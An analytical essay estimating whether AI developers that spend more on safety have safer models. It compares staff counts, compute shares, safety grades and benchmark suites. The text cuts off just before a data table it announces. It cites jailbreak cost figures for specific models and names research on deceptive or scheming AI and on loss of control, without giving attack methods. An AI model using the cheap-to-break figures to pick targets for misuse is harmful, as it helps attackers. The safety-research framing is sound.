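# Do AI developers that invest more in safety have safer models? Comparing developers to estimate the returns

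## What would count as a return on safety investment?

Companies that train and release their own general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, devote part of their staff, money and computing power to making those models safe. Some of this investment goes to research into how models behave. Some goes to safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help, which developers either train into the model or add around it as filters. Developers differ widely in how much they invest, and outside testers find that their models also differ widely in safety. How much of the difference in safety is due to the difference in investment is an open question. Answering it would mean estimating the return on safety investment, which is the change in safety that one more unit of investment causes.

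Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives an outside estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic. The company said this was materially too low. The only figure for xAI, two or three people, is second-hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, repeats it without giving a source.

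*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse, and FAR.AI calls one universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Spending $58 was enough to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and they put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000.

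Anthropic has about 40 to 60 times the safety staff, if the counts are roughly right, and its model costs at least 240 times as much to break. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the kind of number that several economists need and have had to assume.

### Who needs the figure

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a society should give up to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Jones, an economist at Stanford, lets the probability of extinction fall with spending x towards a floor:

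δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how quickly spending removes the removable share. Because α is hard to interpret, Jones restates it as ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on the problem. The baseline value of ξ is 0.5. In the simulations it can take any value between 0 and 0.99, which is nearly its full possible range.

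The best level of spending depends heavily on how effective the spending is. At the baseline, with a 1% risk that materialises after ten years, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. That falls to 7.2% with ξ at 0.2. It also falls with ξ at 0.8, to 12.5%, because more effective spending achieves most of the risk reduction sooner. If spending is five times less effective than the baseline, the best policy is to spend nothing. The same is true in a third of the simulated runs, mostly where the risk is small and the means of reducing it are poor.

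*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes a return on safety spending instead of estimating one. It compares a world with risky AI to one in which a yearly payment guarantees the good outcome, and finds that a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption for that guarantee, even at very low estimates of the danger. This result doesn't establish whether any real spending could provide such a guarantee.

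A model of how developers actually produce safety comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety, and safety follows the production function

s = A·X^α·p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power that goes to safety, p is the performance of the system and A is overall productivity. (This α is a different parameter from the one Jones uses.) A 1% increase in X raises s by α%. The exponent θ captures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The probability that the developer avoids a disaster is s/(1 + s), so s is the odds of a safe outcome.

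Jensen and colleagues assume a power law because performance tends to scale that way with computing power, and two early studies had found something similar on a few safety benchmarks. They acknowledge that the evidence for safety is thin, and they vary the parameters to see what follows instead of estimating α. They find that more expensive computing power makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, where β is the corresponding exponent for performance. A government that does not know α therefore cannot tell whether a tax on computing power would reduce the danger or increase it.

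Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The paper examines a regulator who promises both to cap this hazard and to limit any delay to twelve months. In its main scenario, safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip assigned to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) acknowledges that the assumed productivity is based on opinion, specifically a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan interprets that judgement to mean that a twelve-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

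### The quantity itself

A simple way to pin down the return is to write the measured safety of developer d as

S = a + b·ln(I) + c·C + r·R + u

**S** is the score of the developer's model on a stated safety test. It might come from a refusal benchmark, which measures how often the model declines a fixed set of harmful requests. It might instead come from the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model gives the harmful help requested, reversed so that higher means safer. It might also be the logarithm of FAR.AI's cost figure. The choice matters because a developer can raise S on a refusal benchmark without making anyone safer, through over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests as well.

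**I** is safety investment. The equation uses its logarithm, which assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the score, so going from five researchers to ten adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. **C** is capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. **R** is release strategy, for instance 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and 0 for a model available only through the developer's own service. **u** is everything else that affects the score, such as the safety team's talent, the company's habits and luck. The constant **a** only sets the starting level.

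The return is b. If a developer doubles its investment while capability, release strategy and everything in u stay fixed, the score rises by b times ln 2, or about 0.69b.

This equation is the production function of Jensen and colleagues in another form, with release strategy and an error term added. Taking logarithms of theirs gives ln s = ln A + α·ln X − θ·ln p, so if S were the log-odds of avoiding a disaster and C the log of performance, b would be their α and c would be −θ. A good estimate of b would supply the value of α that their model lacks, provided that a test score could stand in for the odds of disaster. The last part of this section returns to that big assumption.

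For a crude estimate of b from Anthropic and xAI, let S be the log of the cost to break the model and ignore C, R and u. The two scores differ by at least ln(14,000/58), about 5.5, and log investment differs by 3.7 to 4.1, depending on whether xAI has three safety staff or two. That puts b at 1.3 to 1.5 or more, so each doubling of safety staff would multiply the cost of an attack by at least two and a half. This is a return on investment only if Anthropic with three safety staff would have shipped a model that breaks for $58, and nobody knows whether it would have.

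Even a correct b can be misread, because average and marginal returns differ. The average return is the total safety gained divided by the total spent. The marginal return is the safety added by the next unit of spending. In the equation it equals b/I, so it shrinks as investment grows. If two developers have the same b but one invests forty times as much, the next hire adds forty times as much safety at the smaller one. The marginal return is the right input for the models, because the decision is always whether to spend a little more.

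Gan's allocation paper shows how far apart the two can be. In its scenario half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example from studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the share that goes to safety. The first 5% of computing power then supplies half of the current rate of learning. The next 5% adds only about a fifth. Someone who took the average over the first block as a guide to the second would overstate the gain more than twofold. (The square root is itself an assumption.)

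Timing also complicates I. This year's spending is a flow, but the knowledge that protects a model is a stock built up over the years. In Gan's model, every addition to the stock scales down the hazard of all later AI models, and in the baseline the stock never depreciates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also uses a cumulative level of investment, measured in data points collected for safety training, to which both a model's provider and the firms that build products on it contribute. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards in its test to more than a year of steady work. So a developer that halved or doubled its safety team last month would see little change in its safety results today. Current headcount is the easiest thing to count, but it is a rough proxy for the stock.

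### Why anyone compares developers

The clean way to find b would be to give some developers, chosen by lottery, a larger safety budget and test their models a year later. No one has run this experiment, and no one is likely to. But developers already differ widely, by perhaps fortyfold in staffing and more than a hundredfold in the cost of an attack. If investment matters much, its effect should show up across a range that large.

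There are very few developers, though. FAR.AI's first leaderboard covered four models. The equation has four coefficients (a, b, c and r), which can generally be chosen to fit four data points exactly, so the fit would look perfect whether or not investment had any effect.

The variation is also not random, and three problems make developers hard to compare. First, capability is a confounder, a factor that affects both safety investment and measured safety and so creates or hides a link between them. A rich developer can afford both a more capable model and a larger safety team, and capability may itself make a model easier or harder to protect. Second, anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, so release strategy changes what a safety test measures, however much the developer spent. Third, developers choose which results to include in a system card, the document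 in which they report their own tests of a new model, so the published scores may be the flattering ones.

Even with perfect data on all of that, the return would be hard to estimate because safety research also benefits competitors. Developers publish methods, staff change jobs, and a technique that one company paid for can protect a rival's model at little cost. Suppose each of two developers benefits from its own investment and from half of what the other invests. If one spends 100 and the other 10, their effective investments are 105 and 60, and the expected gap in scores falls from 2.3b to about 0.56b. An analyst who looked only at each company's own budget would recover about a quarter of the true return. If each developer benefited fully from the other's investment, the two models would score the same, and the analyst would find no return even though the research had made both models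 safer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives mixed evidence on how strong the leak is in practice. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that the defences are publicly described and already running at other developers. Yet the gap was still more than a hundredfold. Publishing a defence is evidently not enough to spread it, because each developer still has to build it and pay to run it. The gap also suggests that b differs between developers. A developer far behind can copy existing defences, so its next dollar may improve safety a great deal, while the leader has to pay to discover new ones.

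### From a test score to catastrophe risk

All of this concerns a score, whereas Jones needs a probability of extinction and Gan a monthly hazard. The effect of investment on risk is the product of three effects: that of investment on the score, of the score on real misuse, and of misuse on the risk of catastrophe. Comparing developers can at best help estimate the first. If either of the others is close to zero, investment reduces risk very little even when b is large.

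Safety scores are weak evidence about misuse, partly because attackers can choose among models. Someone refused by one model can try another, so FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field depends largely on the weakest model available. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $28,000 may prevent no misuse while breaking Grok 4.5 costs $58, though the money spent on that improvement might prevent a good deal if it were spent at xAI. The dollar figures are also for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools and a limited set of attacks, and FAR.AI does not treat a good result as proof that a model is secure.

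Something similar happens with the risk of catastrophe. In the base case of Jensen and colleagues, each developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, and the world is safe only if none of them does. If one developer has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and another has a 60% chance, the chance of a safe outcome is about 59%. Raising the first to 99.9% adds about half a percentage point, while raising the second to 70% adds about ten. Developers may also respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers racing under a common danger, and builds on earlier work in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. A developer that can make its models safe with less effort could use part of the gain to move faster.

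Jailbreak tests and Gan's papers also address different risks. The tests concern people misusing a model, while the catastrophe in Gan's papers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which Gan attributes to models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A developer could have excellent filters against bioweapons questions and know nothing about how to prevent that loss of control. Jones considers both dangers, so even a perfect estimate of the return on jailbreak defences would cover only part of the risk in Jones's model.

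## How much does each developer invest in safety?

Developers publish very little about what they spend on safety. Outsiders have to estimate it, mostly from staff profiles, research papers, job advertisements and an occasional figure for computing power. Each reflects a different part of the investment, and none is available for every developer.

### Staff

When the developers declined to give any staff numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Olson's column in Mint, it identified 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

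The method can count too many people or too few. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Some of them are not safety staff in any ordinary sense. But Glass.ai can't find employees who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all objected that the estimates were too low, and none provided better ones.

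Anthropic's 119 is the only figure in the column for a single company. Mentat adds roughly 200 for OpenAI, again without a source. If these numbers and the two or three at xAI came from one count, subtraction would leave about 51 for Google DeepMind. But they may well come from different counts with different definitions, which would make that estimate invalid.

A survey should be more accurate than a web search, because companies know how many people they have working on safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades developers on their safety practices, sent companies a questionnaire for the 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. In one question, FLI asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. It told companies to count each person only in their primary team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks,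 from longer-term research.

FLI printed answers from five companies, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" technical staff, all on a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic named four teams and said there were more, and Meta named two. FLI printed no answer from Google DeepMind to this question, and xAI is not among the five companies.

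Job advertisements also give some public evidence of how much developers invest in safety. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in early March 2026 research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and about 50 in research. The report does not separate safety from other research, so the number of safety roles among those 50 is unknown. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single listing can lead to ten hires or to none.

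Headcounts of safety staff go out of date quickly. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers and that David Robinson, the lead writer of the system card for its Astra model, resigned. It is harder to tell how much knowledge OpenAI lost with them. A developer keeps the methods that a departing team has already built into training but loses the judgement of the team's most experienced members.

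Headcounts also give everyone's work equal weight. Olson's column in Mint mentions that one person wrote most of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page set of moral guidelines for its model Claude. Olson offers this as a sign of how little the company puts into safety. It could equally show that headcount is a poor guide to results, since the document sets the standard for everything Claude does.

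AI systems now do some of the safety work as well. In April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly spending on personnel (excluding stock-based pay) for the first time, according to the company's stock-market filing (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, 2026). Anthropic uses Claude for automated evaluations and safety audits, among other tasks. If a safety researcher in 2026 directs several AI agents, 100 researchers may do far more work than 100 did in 2024, even though the headcount is the same.

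### Research output

Another approach is to look at what developers publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tested the common belief that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind some way behind. He collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index. He had a language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its share of safety work changed over time.

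OpenAI's safety share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell, contrary to their reputations. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly left over from 2023, though he acknowledges that its safety work may have held steady while its product teams became more vocal.

The second explanation deserves more weight than Finke gives it. When he posted the study on a discussion forum, one reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the search had missed. Finke agreed to add it in a later version. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so reclassifying one or two can change a year's share considerably. Finke notes that the confidence intervals overlap, or nearly do.

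Comparing the companies is even harder, because a blog and a paper index cover different work. Companies choose which work to announce on their blogs, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for this than Anthropic does. A paper index includes far more of what researchers release, including minor work. One entry can therefore represent a year's work by a large team at one company and a small side project at another, but Finke counts them equally.

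Another reader raised a problem with the denominator, which is the total number of papers a developer publishes. Developers keep most of their work on improving language models secret but publish much of their safety research, and Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science. Suppose two developers each write 20 safety papers and 100 capabilities papers, and each publishes all of its safety papers but only 10 of its capabilities papers. Their measured safety share is 67%, although the true share is 17%. If one of them also publishes 100 papers on biology and physics, its measured share drops to 15%, even though both have invested the same amount in making their language models safe.

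Finke suggests counting preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and weighting them by number of authors. This would fix the mismatch between blog posts and papers, but not the secrecy.

### Computing power and money

In 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, the best-known promise of this kind. The team lasted less than a year, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised resources. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the team did receive, so an analyst can't treat the promised 20% as what OpenAI actually invested in 2023.

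Anthropic has come closest to disclosing a figure. In an analysis published on 17 September 2026, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The company's stock-market filing allows a very rough estimate of that share in dollars. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.95 billion. If the July week was typical and the two figures cover the same kind of work, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in those six months, or about 4% of its total computing bill.

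Both assumptions are very uncertain. A week is short enough that one large training run or batch of safety tests could change the share substantially. Anthropic also chose what to count as safety work, and it does not disclose how it divides computing power between uses.

Even so, the estimate suggests that headcounts leave out the larger part of Anthropic's investment in safety, which is computing power. If each of its 119 safety staff cost $1 million a year (a generous assumption for many roles), their pay would come to about $60 million over the same six months, a sixth of the computing bill. Computing power would still cost more than staff if Anthropic had three times as many safety staff.

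The 6% probably leaves out some safety spending too. Filters that screen conversations run whenever customers use a model, so their cost would normally count as part of serving customers, on which Anthropic spent another $2.38 billion. Yet filters are among the safeguards most likely to affect the results of a jailbreak test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it also monitors its internal coding agents with one of its most advanced reasoning models, running at maximum effort, which may take few staff but a lot of computing power.

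Because the total is growing so fast, safety's share can fall even as spending on it rises. The computing bill for training, research and internal use was at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, about a fifth of what it was a year later. If safety's share had fallen from 20% to 6% over that year, spending on it would still have risen 50% from $240 million. Staff shares can fall in the same way. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's account of the filing, so a safety team that tripled over that time would have shrunk as a share of the company.

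The amount a developer invests in safety is a better measure than the share of its resources for estimating the return per unit invested. The share mostly reflects how the company ranks safety against its other aims. It would be the right measure only if the work needed to keep a model safe grew in proportion to the company's other work, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Who counts as safety staff?

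All of these figures depend on how safety work is defined, and the sources define it differently. Glass.ai counted people who align models with human values, keep them secure or try to prevent them from sending users into psychosis. FLI asked only about technical teams. Meta included its AI security team in its answer, while Z.ai's answer consisted entirely of staff who prevent jailbreaks and build filters. Mentat rightly points out that alignment research, trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs.

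Anthropic's total depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. In an August 2026 post, the company reported moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them would raise the March figure of 119 to about 269, or 2.3 times as many. Counting only those who protect the model from theft or misuse would give a total between those two figures, but nobody outside the company can tell where. A stricter definition that excluded the engineers who build filters and the staff who write policy would lower the figure.

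The problem is worse for a small developer. Z.ai has ten or more safety staff if product safety counts, but its answer to FLI suggests that it has none if only long-term research counts. An equation that uses the logarithm of investment can't include a developer with none, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The right definition of safety investment depends on which kind of safety the analyst wants to explain. Engineers who build filters should affect this year's jailbreak results. Researchers who study how a future model might deceive its developers probably won't, even if their work turns out to be valuable. Security staff who stop outsiders from stealing a model may prevent a disaster without changing the model's score on any refusal benchmark. Comparing the total number of these staff with a jailbreak score would therefore include people whose work could not have affected that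 score.

Anthropic objected to the figure of 119, saying that it builds safety into all its key teams and does not leave it to one function. If 400 product engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do as much safety work as 40 full-time specialists. Neither count would include them, because Glass.ai looked for people in safety roles and FLI told companies to count people by their primary team. But a company can also claim that safety is everyone's job without anyone spending much time on it. Only records of how staff use their time would distinguish the two cases.

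### Written policies as a substitute

Since spending is hard to observe, an analyst might use published policies instead. Many developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how fully they had implemented theirs. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai had not published a framework.

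These answers are a poor measure of investment, even though five companies responded to the same question. Each developer writes its own framework, so a modest one can be fully implemented with little spending, while an ambitious one may remain unfinished after years of heavy spending. Google DeepMind's answer refers to what its policy and the risks it has detected require, so the standard depends partly on how hard the company looks for risks. Of the four companies with a framework, OpenAI is the furthest behind in implementing it, yet it would have the largest safety team according to Mentat's unsourced figures.

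A policy also has no natural unit, so an analyst can't estimate the effect of doubling it, as they could with staff or computing power. And a written commitment may not lead to any spending. OpenAI did not deliver the resources it promised in its Superalignment pledge, even though the pledge was public and contained an exact number.

The table sets the measures side by side. None of them covers DeepSeek.

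| Developer | Safety staff, March 2026 | Technical safety staff reported to FLI | Safety share of publications | Computing power for safety | Own rating of safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | Teams named, no number | Falling | 6% of R&D computing, one week in July 2026 | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | About 200, unconfirmed | Teams named, no number | Rising | 20% promised in 2023, not delivered | In progress |
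| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | No answer | Rising slightly | No figure | Fully implemented |
| xAI | 2 or 3, unconfirmed | Not among the five | Not studied | No figure | Not among the five |
| Meta | Not counted | Teams named, no number | Not studied | No figure | Substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | Not counted | 10+ | Not studied | No figure | None published |

### What bad measurement does to the estimate

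It might seem that errors in measuring investment would only make an estimated return less precise. In fact they also make it too small on average, provided that the errors are random. Write x* for the true logarithm of a developer's safety investment. The analyst sees only x = x* + e, where the error e has nothing to do with the true investment or with the safety score. If the analyst fits a line through safety scores and measured investment, then with enough developers the estimated slope approaches

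b · Var(x*) / (Var(x*) + Var(e))

where b is the true return and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction multiplying b is called the reliability of the measure. It is the share of the observed variation in investment that is real, and any error at all pushes it below one.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with investment along the bottom and safety up the side. Errors in measuring investment move developers left or right but not up or down. Some developers look like heavy investors only because someone overcounted their staff, which doesn't make their models any safer. Others look like light investors but have safer models than their apparent investment would predict. The errors spread the points out sideways, so the line through them is flatter.

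Errors in the counts flatten the estimated return more when developers' true investments are similar. Suppose that true investment typically differs from the average by a factor of 4.5, a standard deviation of 1.5 in logarithms, and that the counts are typically wrong by a factor of two, a standard deviation of 0.69. The reliability is then 2.25/(2.25 + 0.48), or 0.82, and the analyst finds 82% of the true return. If the comparison includes only leading developers, whose investments typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, the same errors reduce the reliability to 0.34, and the analyst finds only about a third of the true return. An error of a factor of two is not a pessimistic assumption, because including one disputed group of engineers could more than double Anthropic's count.

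If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff at every company, each logarithm would be too low by 0.69, and the slope would not change. Anthropic's objection that 119 is far too low therefore matters for the return only if Glass.ai missed a larger share of Anthropic's safety staff than of the other companies'.

That may well have happened, since staff who work on safety within product teams are the hardest to find. In that case the error is no longer random, and it biases the estimated return in the opposite direction. The true gap in investment between Anthropic and the light investors is wider than the measured gap, so the same difference in safety corresponds to a larger difference in investment, and the measured return is too high. For example, counting all 269 people at Anthropic and three at xAI would lower the crude estimate of b based on FAR.AI's attack costs from about 1.5 to about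 1.2.

Adjusting for other differences between developers makes random error more damaging. Suppose capability accounts for half of the variation in true investment. Adjusting for capability then removes half of the real variation needed to estimate the return, but none of the error. In the first example above, the reliability falls from 0.82 to 0.70, and among the leading developers it falls from 0.34 to 0.21. The estimated effect of capability then wrongly includes part of the effect of investment.

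## Do developers with better safety grades have safer models?

Safety grades, an outside body's ratings of a developer's practices, could also substitute for spending figures, and they exist even for DeepSeek. If grades reflect investment, and investment makes models safer, developers with better grades should have models that do better on safety tests. They generally do on the best-known set of grades, but the link is much stronger on some tests than on others, and with only eight developers, much of it could be chance.

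### From evidence to letter grades

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly because their models ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

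FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used system cards, research papers, news reports, public benchmark results and the questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it lets outsiders test too. Current Harms (nine) covers benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, real incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers written policies, and Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing (ten) includes what companies disclose, which voluntary pledges they sign and how they lobby on regulation.

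Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They used an absolute scale, so in principle every company could get an A. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much weight to give, say, a benchmark score relative to a lawsuit. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

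| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
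| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are less precise than the scores, and they seem to be rounded down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though it is a C+ in the text of the index's results. OpenAI had scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published the previous December, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade. Companies with the same grade in a domain can also have different scores. Three companies got a C+ in Risk Assessment, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that OpenAI had the highest score,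 2.54.

The order at the top is more reliable than the order at the bottom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have come first, second and third in each of the last three editions. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 1.02 that December and 0.47 in 2026. Both swings are at least as large as the gap between Z.ai and Mistral in the 2026 table. Some of the movement may reflect real changes at DeepSeek, but the indicators and the panel also changed a little.

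### Do other raters agree?

Two other projects rate developers, each with a narrower scope than the index. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored only written policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They rated twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

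AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates seven companies on what they do to prevent extreme risks. Risk assessment has the largest weight, at 27% of the total score, followed by preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers, at 21%. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

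All three raters put Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies they have in common, but they disagree about the order in between. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, which they attribute to Meta's more explicit commitments, while AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. Rank correlation measures how closely two orders match, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It is 0.9 between the index's overall scores and SaferAI's for the five shared companies, and 0.94 between the index and AI Lab Watch for six.

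This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the raters are not independent. FLI took the indicators and much of the evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's records of published safety research in its Existential Safety domain. The ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

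A developer can also score well on these ratings without having a safe model. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, and they acknowledge that they could not tell whether the process was good or whether the company followed it. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its evaluation results. xAI's framework scored 22% on identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind's, but only 5% on treating those risks, compared with Google DeepMind's 27%.

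Misuse prevention is the AI Lab Watch category closest to what a jailbreak test measures. Anthropic scored 12% in that category, which after weighting contributes 1.4 of its 27 points. About 24 points come from risk assessment, safety research and sharing information about risks. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

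### How much of the grade is a test result?

The index includes test results, so it is awkward to compare its grades with those results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs, because they combine risk assessment with governance, transparency and policy.

Four of the 37 indicators are suites of safety tests, and all four are in Current Harms, a domain with nine indicators that makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers gave those nine indicators equal weight, the tests would determine about 7% of the overall score. If reviewers graded the domain on the tests alone, the tests would determine 17%, so at least 83% of the score comes from other evidence.

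A company can change much of that other evidence without changing its models. One indicator is whether the company answered FLI's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Meta lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. These are reasonable things to grade a company on, but none of them affects how its model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

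Correlating the overall grade with the tests would therefore partly compare the test results with themselves. Leaving out Current Harms removes the direct overlap, but a reviewer who had seen a company's poor test results might still have graded that company more harshly in other categories.

### The four test suites

The suites measure quite different things, and one of them runs in the opposite direction from the rest.

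| Suite | What it tests | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (Stanford) | Five tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias and the balance between helpfulness and caution | 0 to 1, higher is safer |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (hosted by Stanford) | 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories based on regulations and company policies | Share refused, higher is safer |
| TrustLLM (45 research institutions) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness, with over 30 datasets | 0 to 1, higher is better |
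| AI Dashboard (Center for AI Safety, or CAIS) | Attacks on AI agents, hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harm in text-based games | 0 to 100, lower is safer |

Every request in AIR-Bench breaks a rule, so over-refusal doesn't lower a model's score. HELM Safety penalises over-refusal to some extent, because one of its five tests, XSTest, measures whether a model is helpful as well as harmless. Two of the six parts of TrustLLM, truthfulness and robustness, are closer to general reliability than to safety from misuse.

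The next table shows the figures FLI collected for each suite in May 2026, beside each developer's average letter grade in the five domains other than Current Harms. The average uses FLI's conversion, in which a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, and an F is 0. Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the suites, which leaves eight developers.

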